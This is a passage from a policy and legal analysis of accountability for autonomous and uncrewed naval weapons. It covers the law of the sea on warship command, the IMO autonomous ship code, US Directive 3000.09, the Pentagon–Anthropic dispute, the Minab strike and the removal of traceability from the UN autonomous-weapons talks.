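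The students also had their own accurate information on the map, which let them find what the aid had missed. A naval officer may depend on the same sensors as the software. Without an independent source, like those that could have corrected the Gettysburg's picture, c will be low for errors caused by faulty sensors, however good the software's explanations are.

Other differences favour trained crews. The students were still improving when the experiments ended, after about two hours on a task that operators would practise for months. Experts may also know which parts of a display to check and how the software tends to fail. Tatasciore and colleagues call for tests with experts in more realistic simulations.

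We can therefore infer little about any particular warship from the percentages. The tendency to agree more readily with a machine that gives explanations has better support, since it appeared on average across six experiments, although these came from one research group and used much the same task. That is reason enough not to assume that a fuller display will help people catch more errors.

A navy could measure c and f for its own crews by planting false recommendations in exercises without warning them. This would take many trials because errors are rare. If the software is right 95% of the time, 200 realistic engagements would contain only about ten errors, and if a crew caught seven of them, its true catch rate could be from about 35% to 93%. To get enough errors, the navy would need to plant them more often than they occur naturally, which would make the crew more suspicious and so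 overstate c. It could offset this by hiding a few planted errors among long runs of ordinary exercises and pooling the results from many ships.

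## Who commands an uncrewed warship under the law of the sea

Before a reviewer can ask how well an officer supervised a vessel, they need to know which officer it was. On a crewed warship this is rarely in doubt, because the captain is aboard. The law of the sea has long made a warship's special rights depend on having such a person. Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that:

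- belongs to a state's armed forces
- bears external marks of its nationality
- is under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list
- has a crew under regular armed forces discipline.

According to The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* (2023), the definition of a warship was meant to distinguish warships from privateers, the private ships that governments once licensed to attack enemy trade. *The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024) traces the command and crew requirements to a 1907 Hague convention. Cheema and Sarandinaki, US Navy lawyers giving their own views, argue that the drafters wanted to put warships under state oversight and military discipline rather than to ensure that people were aboard. On either account, a reviewer can start with a named officer whom the state has appointed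 and can punish.

### Two boats, one article

Suppose a navy has two identical patrol boats. Sailors at a shore station steer one by remote control. The other runs on its own software for days, within orders an officer signed.

Both belong to the armed forces, though this would be less clear if a contractor owned them and sold their services to the navy. Both are probably ships too, but the law has no single definition of "ship". In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Commander Caroline Tuckett, then the Royal Navy's lead adviser on international law, said she stopped counting after 13 definitions. The navy had registered even a small survey craft as a vessel because it was capable of navigation.

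Either boat can carry national markings, but these help other mariners less than they would on a crewed ship because nobody aboard can answer questions. Tuckett said that the Royal Navy usually works out what an unfamiliar vessel intends by hailing it on the radio and hoping that someone on the bridge answers.

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to be under an officer's command but does not specify where the officer must be. An officer ashore can command a remotely controlled boat about as fully as a captain aboard, as long as the radio link works. The officer responsible for an autonomous boat exercises a kind of command by choosing its task and limits, but may not know what the boat is doing at a given moment.

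The crew requirement is the hardest to apply. The article's phrase "manned by a crew" most naturally means people on the ship. It can fairly easily cover the first boat, because the sailors at the consoles do a crew's work and are under naval discipline. While the second boat runs by itself, nobody is doing that work. The navy could count the people who plan the boat's missions and maintain it as its crew, but the software would still make the choices at sea, and the navy can repair software but not punish it for ignoring an order.

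### Warship, equipment or something new

The U.S. Navy (2022) takes the most permissive position. Its legal handbook for commanders says that neither the commanding officer nor the crew has to be aboard a warship, which "may be remotely commanded, crewed, and operated". The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of it, including this definition, as customary law. The British position has moved in the same direction. *Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment* (Park, 2026), written by the head of the Royal Navy's legal branch, says that one consequence of counting as a vessel is that a system may be a warship. The Canadian academic Martyn (2025), in *Robotic Kraken*, also wants lawyers to let the definition evolve, and would include underwater drones.

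Cheema and Sarandinaki extend this reading to fully autonomous vessels. In their view, the master of such a vessel is whoever the state appoints, and that person is responsible for it however little they take part in its decisions. A reviewer would then know who is responsible, but a state could satisfy this version of Article 29 by adding an officer's name to a list, even if the officer did not understand the software. Such an officer would fail the tracing condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed.

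Another reading is that the craft is equipment. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains that an American uncrewed craft may take part in hostilities if the head of the Navy designates it a warship, or if a warship launches it and it acts as an extension of that ship. In the second case, the captain of the launching ship is the obvious person to question. Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, think many uncrewed craft may not be ships.

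Under the British Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), a registration committee decides whether each craft is a vessel or equipment. Every vessel must have an "accountable person" in the ministry, but low-risk equipment may stay off the register. This exemption is convenient for a harbour survey, but a navy should not be able to classify an armed craft as equipment and then lose track of who is accountable for it.

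Some commentators would prefer a new legal class for uncrewed craft. The Strategist's article does not propose one, but finds full autonomy hard to reconcile with the command and crew requirements, and suggests designers may have to adapt their vessels to the law. Tuckett saw no need to amend the convention. Where a rule assumes a crew, her navy asks whether the uncrewed vessel achieves the same result at least as well.

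The American reading is convincing for a boat that people steer from shore, because they do what the article requires of a commander and crew. It is weak for a boat that runs alone for days. State practice is also unsettled. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, found that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all treat at least some uncrewed craft as ships, but that this agreement was not yet enough to make customary law. For now each state largely decides for itself, and other states may object.

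### Immunity and the right to attack

Sovereign immunity protects a craft from arrest, search or inspection by another state. The convention gives it not only to warships but also to other government ships on non-commercial service, and Tuckett claimed it for British equipment as well. Other states do not always respect such claims. In December 2016, a Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it five days after the seizure.

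Immunity makes outside review harder. If an uncrewed warship sank a trawler and then drifted ashore in the trawler's home country, investigators there could not open it to read its logs without the flag state's permission. In its handbook, the U.S. Navy also interprets immunity as protecting the identity of everyone aboard and of the weapons. Although Article 29 may guarantee that a responsible officer exists, the victims' government might not learn who it is. That government can still hold the flag state responsible without anyone examining an individual's decision, just as Albania was held responsible in the Corfu Channel case.

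According to the House of Lords' *UNCLOS* (2022), the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that under the law of naval warfare, only warships may use offensive force in wartime, including missile strikes, minelaying and blockade. The ministry also said that Article 29 requires the state to have an accountable system of discipline for the people who operate its warships.

By November 2021, the Royal Navy had registered 23 of its uncrewed craft as government vessels on non-commercial service. That status gave them immunity and rights of passage but no right to attack. One of them, MADFOX, had already tested a missile launcher. According to the Ministry of Defence, the navy would have had to change the boat's status before using that launcher against an enemy.

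Cheema and Sarandinaki concede that warship status may matter less in practice, because the law already lets navies use many military devices that are not warships. A torpedo, for example, needs no commissioned captain. An explosive boat that destroys itself, as many of Ukraine's do, resembles a torpedo, but a boat that fires missiles and returns is harder to describe that way.

The American test vessels Ranger and Mariner reportedly had civilian captains aboard in 2023, and a large red button that stopped the vessel and returned it to manual control. Civilian command would normally make a vessel an auxiliary, which may supply warships but may not attack. Having a naval officer command remotely might solve that problem, but the button means that a civilian could overrule the officer. After an accident, a reviewer would have to ask both the captain and the officer why they had not intervened.

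### The code for merchant ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has gone further than navies in writing down who is in charge. In May 2026 it adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032.

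Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore. The code also covers remote operations centres, from which people control or monitor these ships. An IMO working group had agreed in 2023 that the master should always have the means to intervene, and that one master may be responsible for several uncrewed ships at once. The principles, as Cheema and Sarandinaki list them, set no maximum number.

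In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) analysed a late draft of the code because the final text was not yet public. She found that it excludes warships, as the main treaty on safety at sea (SOLAS) does. She also saw a contradiction in the draft, which defines autonomous ships by their ability to run without human interaction but requires human oversight and control. The contradiction seems less serious if oversight means being able to take over rather than approving each turn of the rudder.

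IMO's announcement lists remote operations and connectivity among the areas with new requirements, but describes no rule on transferring a ship between controllers or on saving data. Friedman's analysis does not cover those subjects either. Older rules are more specific, and IMO says autonomous ships must also follow them where they apply.

SOLAS requires cargo ships of 3,000 gross tonnage or more built since July 2002 to carry a voyage data recorder. Current models save the ship's position, speed, radar picture, alarms, and rudder and engine orders, along with radio traffic and conversation on the bridge. They keep at least 48 hours of data in a fixed capsule and in another that floats free if the ship sinks, and at least 30 days in a unit inside the ship. On an uncrewed ship, the bridge microphones would record no conversation, so a recorder serving the same purpose has to cover the control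 centre too.

The international rules on watchkeeping forbid an officer to hand over the watch to someone who seems unfit to take it. Before taking over, the relieving officer must check the ship's position, course, nearby traffic and any faulty equipment. If a manoeuvre to avoid danger is under way, the handover must wait until it is finished.

Navies could adopt most of this. Britain's defence ministry already requires its vessels to achieve results at least as good as those SOLAS demands, although the treaty exempts them. A named master, a recorder at both ends of the control link and a proper handover would cost little and reveal nothing to an enemy. But navies cannot keep constant power to intervene when a vessel is submerged or jammed, so it has to rely on orders signed beforehand.

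SOLAS also requires a master who receives a distress call and decides not to help to record the reason in the log. Park notes that the Royal Navy is waiting for IMO's guidance before it decides how a fully autonomous craft should meet the duty to help. A navy could still extend the logging rule to weapons by requiring an officer who considers withdrawing a vessel's permission to fire, and decides against it, to record why.

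### One officer and six vessels

In wartime, a navy stations six armed uncrewed vessels outside a port. A lieutenant ashore supervises all of them, under a squadron commander whom the navy lists as commanding officer of each. When a vessel classifies a contact as an attack boat, it sends an alert and fires 60 seconds later unless the lieutenant forbids it. One night, vessel 4 sinks a fishing boat:

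| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:20 | Salt spray blocks vessel 4's camera |
| 02:00 | The lieutenant takes over the watch |
| 02:11:00 | Vessel 2 is close to a collision, so the lieutenant starts steering it |
| 02:13:10 | Vessel 4 sends its alert |
| 02:13:50 | The alert reaches the lieutenant's screen over a slow link |
| 02:14:10 | Vessel 4 fires |
| 02:14:25 | The lieutenant opens the alert |

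An investigator with only vessel 4's data would conclude that the lieutenant ignored a warning for 75 seconds. The shore station's data show that the lieutenant had 20 seconds before the shot and used them to keep another vessel from colliding. The verdict would be much harsher if the screen recording showed the alert open at 02:13:55 and the lieutenant watching it without acting.

The blocked camera matters more than those 20 seconds, because someone who knew about it could have withdrawn vessel 4's permission to fire. If the previous officer mentioned the camera at the handover, the lieutenant had 11 quiet minutes to do so. If the previous officer didn't mention it but the fault had appeared on the shore display, that officer has more to explain. A handover record of "all vessels normal, watch relieved" would not show whether the officer mentioned the camera or whether the fault had appeared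 on the display.

To review the lieutenant's conduct, an investigator would need:

- **The watch log:** who was supervising each vessel at every moment, its operating mode and permission to fire, which alerts were waiting, any call for help, and the reasons for important decisions, including decisions to leave things as they were.
- **The handover record:** the time at which each vessel changed hands, its known faults, nearby traffic and current orders, and the relieving officer's acceptance.
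- **The vessel data:** what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, when the vessel sent each alert, and every command it received, with the sender's identity.
- **The shore station data:** when each alert arrived, what the lieutenant had open on the screen, and what people in the room said.

The clocks must agree, or the record will not show the 40-second delay. Officers should also hand over one vessel at a time. With six vessels, one will often be mid-manoeuvre, and the outgoing officer should keep control of it until it is clear. Two officers would then share the group for a few minutes, so each vessel should record whose commands it is accepting. The same applies when control passes to another centre or to a ship at sea, since each side may believe the other has the vessel.

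Even complete records of the watch would not show whether the lieutenant could have done the job. Suppose each vessel raises an alert every half-hour on average, and each alert takes three minutes to resolve. Six vessels produce 12 alerts an hour, or 36 minutes of work. If the alerts arrive at random, there is a 60% chance that the lieutenant will be busy when a new one comes in. With two vessels, the chance would be 20%.

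The squadron commander, or someone more senior, decided that one lieutenant could supervise six vessels. On a crewed ship, an overwhelmed watch officer can call the captain to the bridge, and the captain has only that ship to think about. Here one captain commands all six vessels and may be asleep at home. The investigator should ask for the trials or exercises that justified assigning six vessels to one watch officer, and find out whether any earlier watch officer had complained that six was too many.

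## United States policy on human judgement in the use of force

If the six vessels outside the port had been American, the officials who put them under one lieutenant would have had to follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the latest publicly known version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As an article in Lawfare points out, the policy bans no type of weapon. It mainly determines which weapons need an extra review by senior officials.

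An updated directive is overdue, though one may exist unpublished. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A 2023 law requires it to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some legislators may know whether an unpublished version exists. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. If it is now revised yearly, an investigator would have to establish which version applied when officials approved a weapon and which applied when it fired.

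The memorandum reveals little about the new text. It does not mention human judgement, but it requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and its results and correct it when necessary. This requirement could strengthen the policy for weapons with a live link. It would help investigators less, because people can monitor a system without saving a record of what it did.

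### What the phrase requires

The 2023 directive requires a weapon's design to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", but it does not define "appropriate". This requirement applies to the design, so a weapon can meet it even if the officer in charge gave a particular attack no thought. A separate provision requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

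The phrase does not require a person to approve each target, watch the attack or be able to stop it. The directive does require a weapon to finish its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A submerged vehicle that has lost contact cannot get that input, so its only option would be to break off.

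In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, the US government explained its choice of the word "judgement". According to Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, the phrase on human judgement has been a centrepiece of the American position at the talks. The government argued in the paper that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends has control of the weapon but exercises little judgement. A commander can also exercise judgement through automation, for example by choosing a weapon that homes in more accurately on the intended target.

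The point about reflexive approval is right, and critics of autonomous weapons make it too. But it supports requiring both judgement and control, because an officer with no working link to a weapon cannot act on good judgement. A policy that requires only judgement leaves open whether anyone must still be able to act when the facts change.

### Interfaces, audits and tests

The directive's rules on interfaces are its clearest provisions on legibility. Operators must be able to see which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. They also need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Feedback on status might have helped the Gettysburg's new watch, who did not know that their IFF was failing.

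The rules are vaguer about the target, and none of them expressly entitles the operator to see what the sensors detected or why the software chose that object. Another clause requires that "relevant personnel" be able to understand, audit and explain the weapon's technology and the data it draws on, but these people could be engineers working months later. The clause also requires this only to the extent appropriate to the possible consequences of a mistaken attack or of tampering.

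Engineers can audit a program without a record of any particular attack, and the directive does not expressly require one. It does require the collection of data from weapons already in service, as the Pentagon's test director orders, mainly to check that later changes have not degraded safety features. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft Senate defence bill from June that would go further. The bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text's path through Congress was uncertain.

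The directive's most demanding requirements are for testing. The Pentagon must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again after software changes. It may not have the staff to do so. Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut the test director's office by two-thirds.

Much of this effort goes into checking that the weapon does what people intend. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The checks guard against a weapon departing from its orders, but they help less when people misunderstand the situation. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, for example, meant to destroy the aircraft he fired at, but he had mistaken an airliner for a fighter.

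### What is exempt at sea

The directive does not cover mines, which leave people the least chance to change their minds, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, which could arguably include an explosive boat steered by video. It also excludes unarmed craft, so its interface rules would not have applied to one like the boat that capsized a towboat off California in 2025.

Other weapons must meet the directive's general standards but do not need the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular enemy flotilla, but not a type of vessel. The imaginary order that allowed an underwater vehicle to sink any submarine of the enemy's class would therefore have needed the senior review.

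Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships are also exempt from the review if they fire at equipment rather than people and are meant to stop sudden or massed attacks. This exemption covers guns such as Phalanx. A similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels does not mention sudden or massed attacks. This looser wording is hard to justify because nobody's life is at stake aboard an uncrewed vessel. The directive also leaves unclear whether a speedboat carrying four people counts as equipment.

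### A patrol vessel goes through approval

Suppose the US Navy wants an armed uncrewed vessel to patrol a strait and fire on minelaying boats that its software recognises, unless an officer ashore forbids it. The vessel is an autonomous weapon system because the Navy has specified only a type of target. Since it would hunt those targets rather than defend anything, it needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

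The last column of the table is partly inference, since the directive provides for no publication of these records.

| Stage | Main requirement | Record | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The Navy works out whether the vessel needs senior review | A written determination, if it claims an exemption | Navy and Pentagon purchasing officials |
| Before development | Officials verify that the design allows for human judgement and limits risks to non-targets | Request, test plans, preliminary legal review, approval | The approving officials and their working group |
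| Testing | Realistic trials, including enemy countermeasures | Test data and results | Navy and Pentagon testers |
| Before fielding | Officials verify that the interface, training and safeguards work | Final legal review, training records, second approval | The approving officials and their working group |
| Use | Commanders stay within what officials approved | Mission orders and whatever logs the Navy has chosen to keep | The chain of command and official investigators |
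| Modification | New tests, and a new review if the changes are substantial | Further test results, possibly a new request | Testers, and sometimes the approving officials |

If the vessel sank a fishing boat at night a year later, the Navy's investigators would want the approval file as much as the vessel's log. Whoever sent the vessel out would have the most to explain if it had been approved only for daylight, but the officials who approved it would if they had cleared it for night use based on daytime trials. The directive gives the fishermen's government no right to see the file or the log.

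The Navy could also have avoided the senior review by describing the vessel as one that fires only in its own defence. The Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to require officials to document that claim before development and again before fielding. Commanders would then need senior approval to send the vessel to hunt for targets, but nobody would notice a breach without comparing the mission orders with the original determination.

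The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the directive still requires testing and a legal review of the weapon. The vessel would then have test results and a legal opinion, but perhaps no document in which senior officials explained why its level of human judgement was appropriate.

A planned reorganisation complicates the first stage. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a new headquarters that would bring together the military's drone efforts, have "service-like authorities" and reach initial capability by October 2027. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. If the new command will buy weapons itself, the revised directive should add it to that list.

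### Flexibility and its price

Defenders of the directive can argue that it has to cover a wide range of weapons. An operator has about two seconds to stop a close-in gun from firing at a supersonic missile, while a commander may have a week to plan an underwater patrol. Any single standard of judgement would either rule out the gun or be too low for the patrol. The directive also leaves responsibility with the people who authorise and use the weapon, whatever its software does. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls that many people inside the Pentagon had believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, while campaigners outside thought the Pentagon was stockpiling them. On that account, a clear approval process corrects both mistakes.

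Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old one, and the Arms Control Association noted that it still did not explain the central phrase. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic added that the policy binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

The secrecy of the reviews makes the vague standard worse. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Either nothing had met the criteria in seven years, or the Pentagon had used waivers. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Only federal employees and military personnel sit on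 the working group that advises the reviewers. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so the review is not wholly internal, but the public still cannot tell what level of human judgement officials have accepted as appropriate.

Flexibility is a good reason to avoid a single threshold, but not to leave the level of human judgement chosen for a particular weapon unstated. Each approval could specify who is expected to judge what, when, and with what information. For the patrol vessel, it might require the officer ashore to check every alert against the camera picture and allow at least 60 seconds for each check. An investigator could then compare what happened with what the approval required, and the Pentagon could still set a different level for the next weapon.

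British policy is about as flexible as American policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or limits set in advance. The ministry's rulebook for applying that policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), has one advantage over the American Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapon systems. The rulebook covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises people.

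### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

In a public statement of Anthropic's position in February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He said that it wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

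Both men accepted that the Pentagon should not at present hand attacks over to Claude, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could make that a condition of sale. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the administration told agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge later temporarily blocked both measures, according to Hoodline (2026), citing CBS News.

The June memorandum adopted the Pentagon's position, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. There is a serious case for this, because a commander should not lose a system mid-battle over a contract dispute, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. The rule on changes would also help investigators, who need to know which version of the software was running.

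Anthropic's worry is harder to dismiss when lawfulness is the only limit on use. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons after review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive or waive the review. A supplier that accepted any lawful use was therefore relying on a policy that was about to change, and on reviews whose results it might never see. Another difficulty, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is that there is no agreement about what an autonomous weapon is. The directive's definition covers Phalanx, which is probably not what either side had in mind.

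### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. During the war, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

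The deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign are much better established than any link between them. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, it had played in the strike. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November.

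These explanations could all be partly true. If an old database still listed the school as a military building, software might have passed on the error, and a person might have approved the target because the target file looked polished. Investigators would call that stale intelligence, automation bias, or both, depending on what the person could have checked. To decide, they would need the date of the last image of the site, the file as it appeared on the screen, the warnings and who received them, and the time the approving officer spent reviewing the file.

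US officials say that a human decides what to strike, and Amodei has also said that a human makes the final decision. Even if that is true of Minab, it does not show how much judgement the person exercised, and neither do the published figures. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each, and planners may have studied many of the targets for months beforehand.

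Directive 3000.09 might not have helped much here even if everyone had followed it. It covers only weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to software that only compiles and ranks targets. A missile sent to a place that a person selected is at most semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The department's general principles for AI, which call for auditable methods and data sources, would still apply to Maven, but they do not specify which records of each decision to keep.

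In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the revised directive would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations (Vincent, 2026). Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would bring target-ranking software under the directive's rules on interfaces and testing. That change alone would not produce a record of decisions like the one at Minab, so the revised directive would also have to require one.

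## The United Nations talks and the removal of traceability, 2024 to 2026

For about two months in 2026, a draft text at the United Nations included a recommendation that autonomous weapons be traceable, so that people could later reconstruct what a weapon had done. Negotiators removed the recommendation shortly before adopting the text. The text is not a treaty, but states may base one on it. If that treaty contains no rule on records, each navy will continue to decide what its own weapons record.

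The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts mines, incendiary weapons and a few other arms through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

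The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as delegations commented. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomed the common ground in an early version and urged states to negotiate new law without delay. States spent two more years working on the text's elements.

### Four words, in and out

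The recommendation covered four qualities: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Pakistan's delegate explained them on 2 September 2026, during the group's last session. A weapon is predictable if people can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable if it behaves that way consistently. Both matter before an attack, when a commander has to judge the likely effects. Without traceability and explainability, nobody can properly investigate the attack afterwards or hold a person accountable for it. The delegate's speech is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial transcripts produced by speech-recognition software.

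All four terms appeared in an earlier version of the rolling text but not in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. Under the December version, states would still have to test weapons in realistic simulations, provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and have effective ways of investigating incidents, but it did not mention keeping records.

In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, asked for the four terms to be restored. By July, paragraph 39(c) of the Chair's draft report included them again. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to retain that paragraph.

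| Date | Version | The four terms |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Earlier rolling text | Present |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Absent |
| July 2026 | Draft report, paragraph 39(c) | Present |
| August 2026 | Chair's suggestions, paragraph 40(c) | Present, and extended to the weapon's effects |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | Present with an explanation, but explainability has a lower standing |
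| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report | Absent |

According to United Nations transcripts, the Chair told delegations on the morning of 3 September that he had clarified what the terms required in this context. That afternoon, Peru welcomed the provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, but Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three.

The next day the Chair suspended the formal meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked the member states to finish the report in another room at 7:30 p.m. (United Nations transcript, 4 September). They adopted it in the early hours of 5 September, though officially it was still the 4th. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version no longer contained any of the four terms. It blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but does not identify who insisted on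 deleting the terms.

### Unclear or unwelcome

In the debate on 2 September, Russia, India and Israel all complained that the terms were unclear. Russia said it did not understand what the concepts meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to help define them. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable", but objected that "explainable" and "traceable" do not come from international humanitarian law (IHL) and that nobody knew what they would require of a weapon's designers. Israel also wanted those two words removed, and worried that requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable might suggest more certainty than the law demands.

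The complaint has some merit, because delegates could take "traceable" alone to mean several things. Britain's delegate took it to mean that people can reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output, and warned against reading it as the ability to trace a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. India objected to "traceable" but, in the same speech, asked for "proper tracing and record keeping" throughout a weapon's life to keep it away from terrorists. Such records would show who had held the weapon but not what it had done.

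States could have agreed on one meaning, as Russia suggested. The Chair's draft of 3 September tried to explain the terms, but they were still removed. The explanation may have been too weak, but some objections had little to do with clarity. China asked the group to delete three of the four terms, keeping only "reliable", to respect states' sovereign jurisdiction and different military circumstances. Russia also wanted to delete a separate paragraph on national mechanisms for investigating possible violations, which it called an attempt to interfere in internal affairs.

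The United States argued that no existing legal rule requires people to understand a weapon in the abstract. It proposed a version of the requirement tied to the rules on attack, under which states would test the weapon's reliability. This has the advantage of giving the understanding a purpose, but testing takes place before use and leaves no record of a particular attack.

On the other side, Italy called traceability and explainability important safeguards for responsible use and against unintended engagements. It added that people who know how a system reaches its results can better find its biases. Norway pointed out that the paragraph was only a recommendation, meant to help states carry out the law without repeating it word for word. Ireland mainly wanted the concepts mentioned so that later negotiators could take them up.

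Türkiye unintentionally gave one of the better reasons for keeping records. It argued that when a weapon selects and attacks a target without human intervention, the law is unsettled on which individual is responsible, or "on what factual basis". The Chair replied that the text included terms such as traceability precisely because of this difficulty. Records can supply much of the factual basis that Türkiye said was uncertain, although they cannot settle who is legally responsible.

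### How predictable is predictable enough?

The July draft had required weapons to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. In August the Chair removed that word as ambiguous, and Türkiye objected that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a learning system, or of any complex system. France, Singapore, Australia and Japan also wanted a qualifier. Pakistan's argument seemed to weigh against one. Under the draft, a person had to determine from the anticipated effects that an attack would be lawful, and nobody can do that for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot anticipate.

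The two positions are closer than they sound. Suppose, for example, that trials have shown that an uncrewed patrol boat's software mistakes 1% of fishing boats for attackers. If 20 fishing boats pass in a night and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If 200 pass, the chance is about 87%.

Türkiye is right that certainty is impossible, because nobody can predict which boat the software will misidentify. But the commander can predict the risk and keep the weapon out of busy waters, which is the kind of judgement Pakistan meant. The commander cannot make that judgement in heavy rain if nobody has measured the error rate in those conditions. "Adequately" therefore seems a reasonable addition, provided people assess adequacy for the waters and weather in which they will use the weapon.

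### A sentence about logs

Britain proposed dropping "traceable" and keeping only "explainable", because it regarded the two as closely related. But a weapon can be explainable without being traceable, for instance when it follows a simple rule but nobody saves its sensor data.

Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which took part as observers, suggested putting the substance of the terms elsewhere in the text instead of arguing over the labels. Their joint statement is in the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 2 September. Most of the substance was already in the draft. The draft banned the use of weapons whose effects people could not anticipate, which covers predictability. The provisions on testing and bias dealt with reliability, and other paragraphs called for people to understand the weapon's limits. The observers found that traceability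 was the least represented of the terms.

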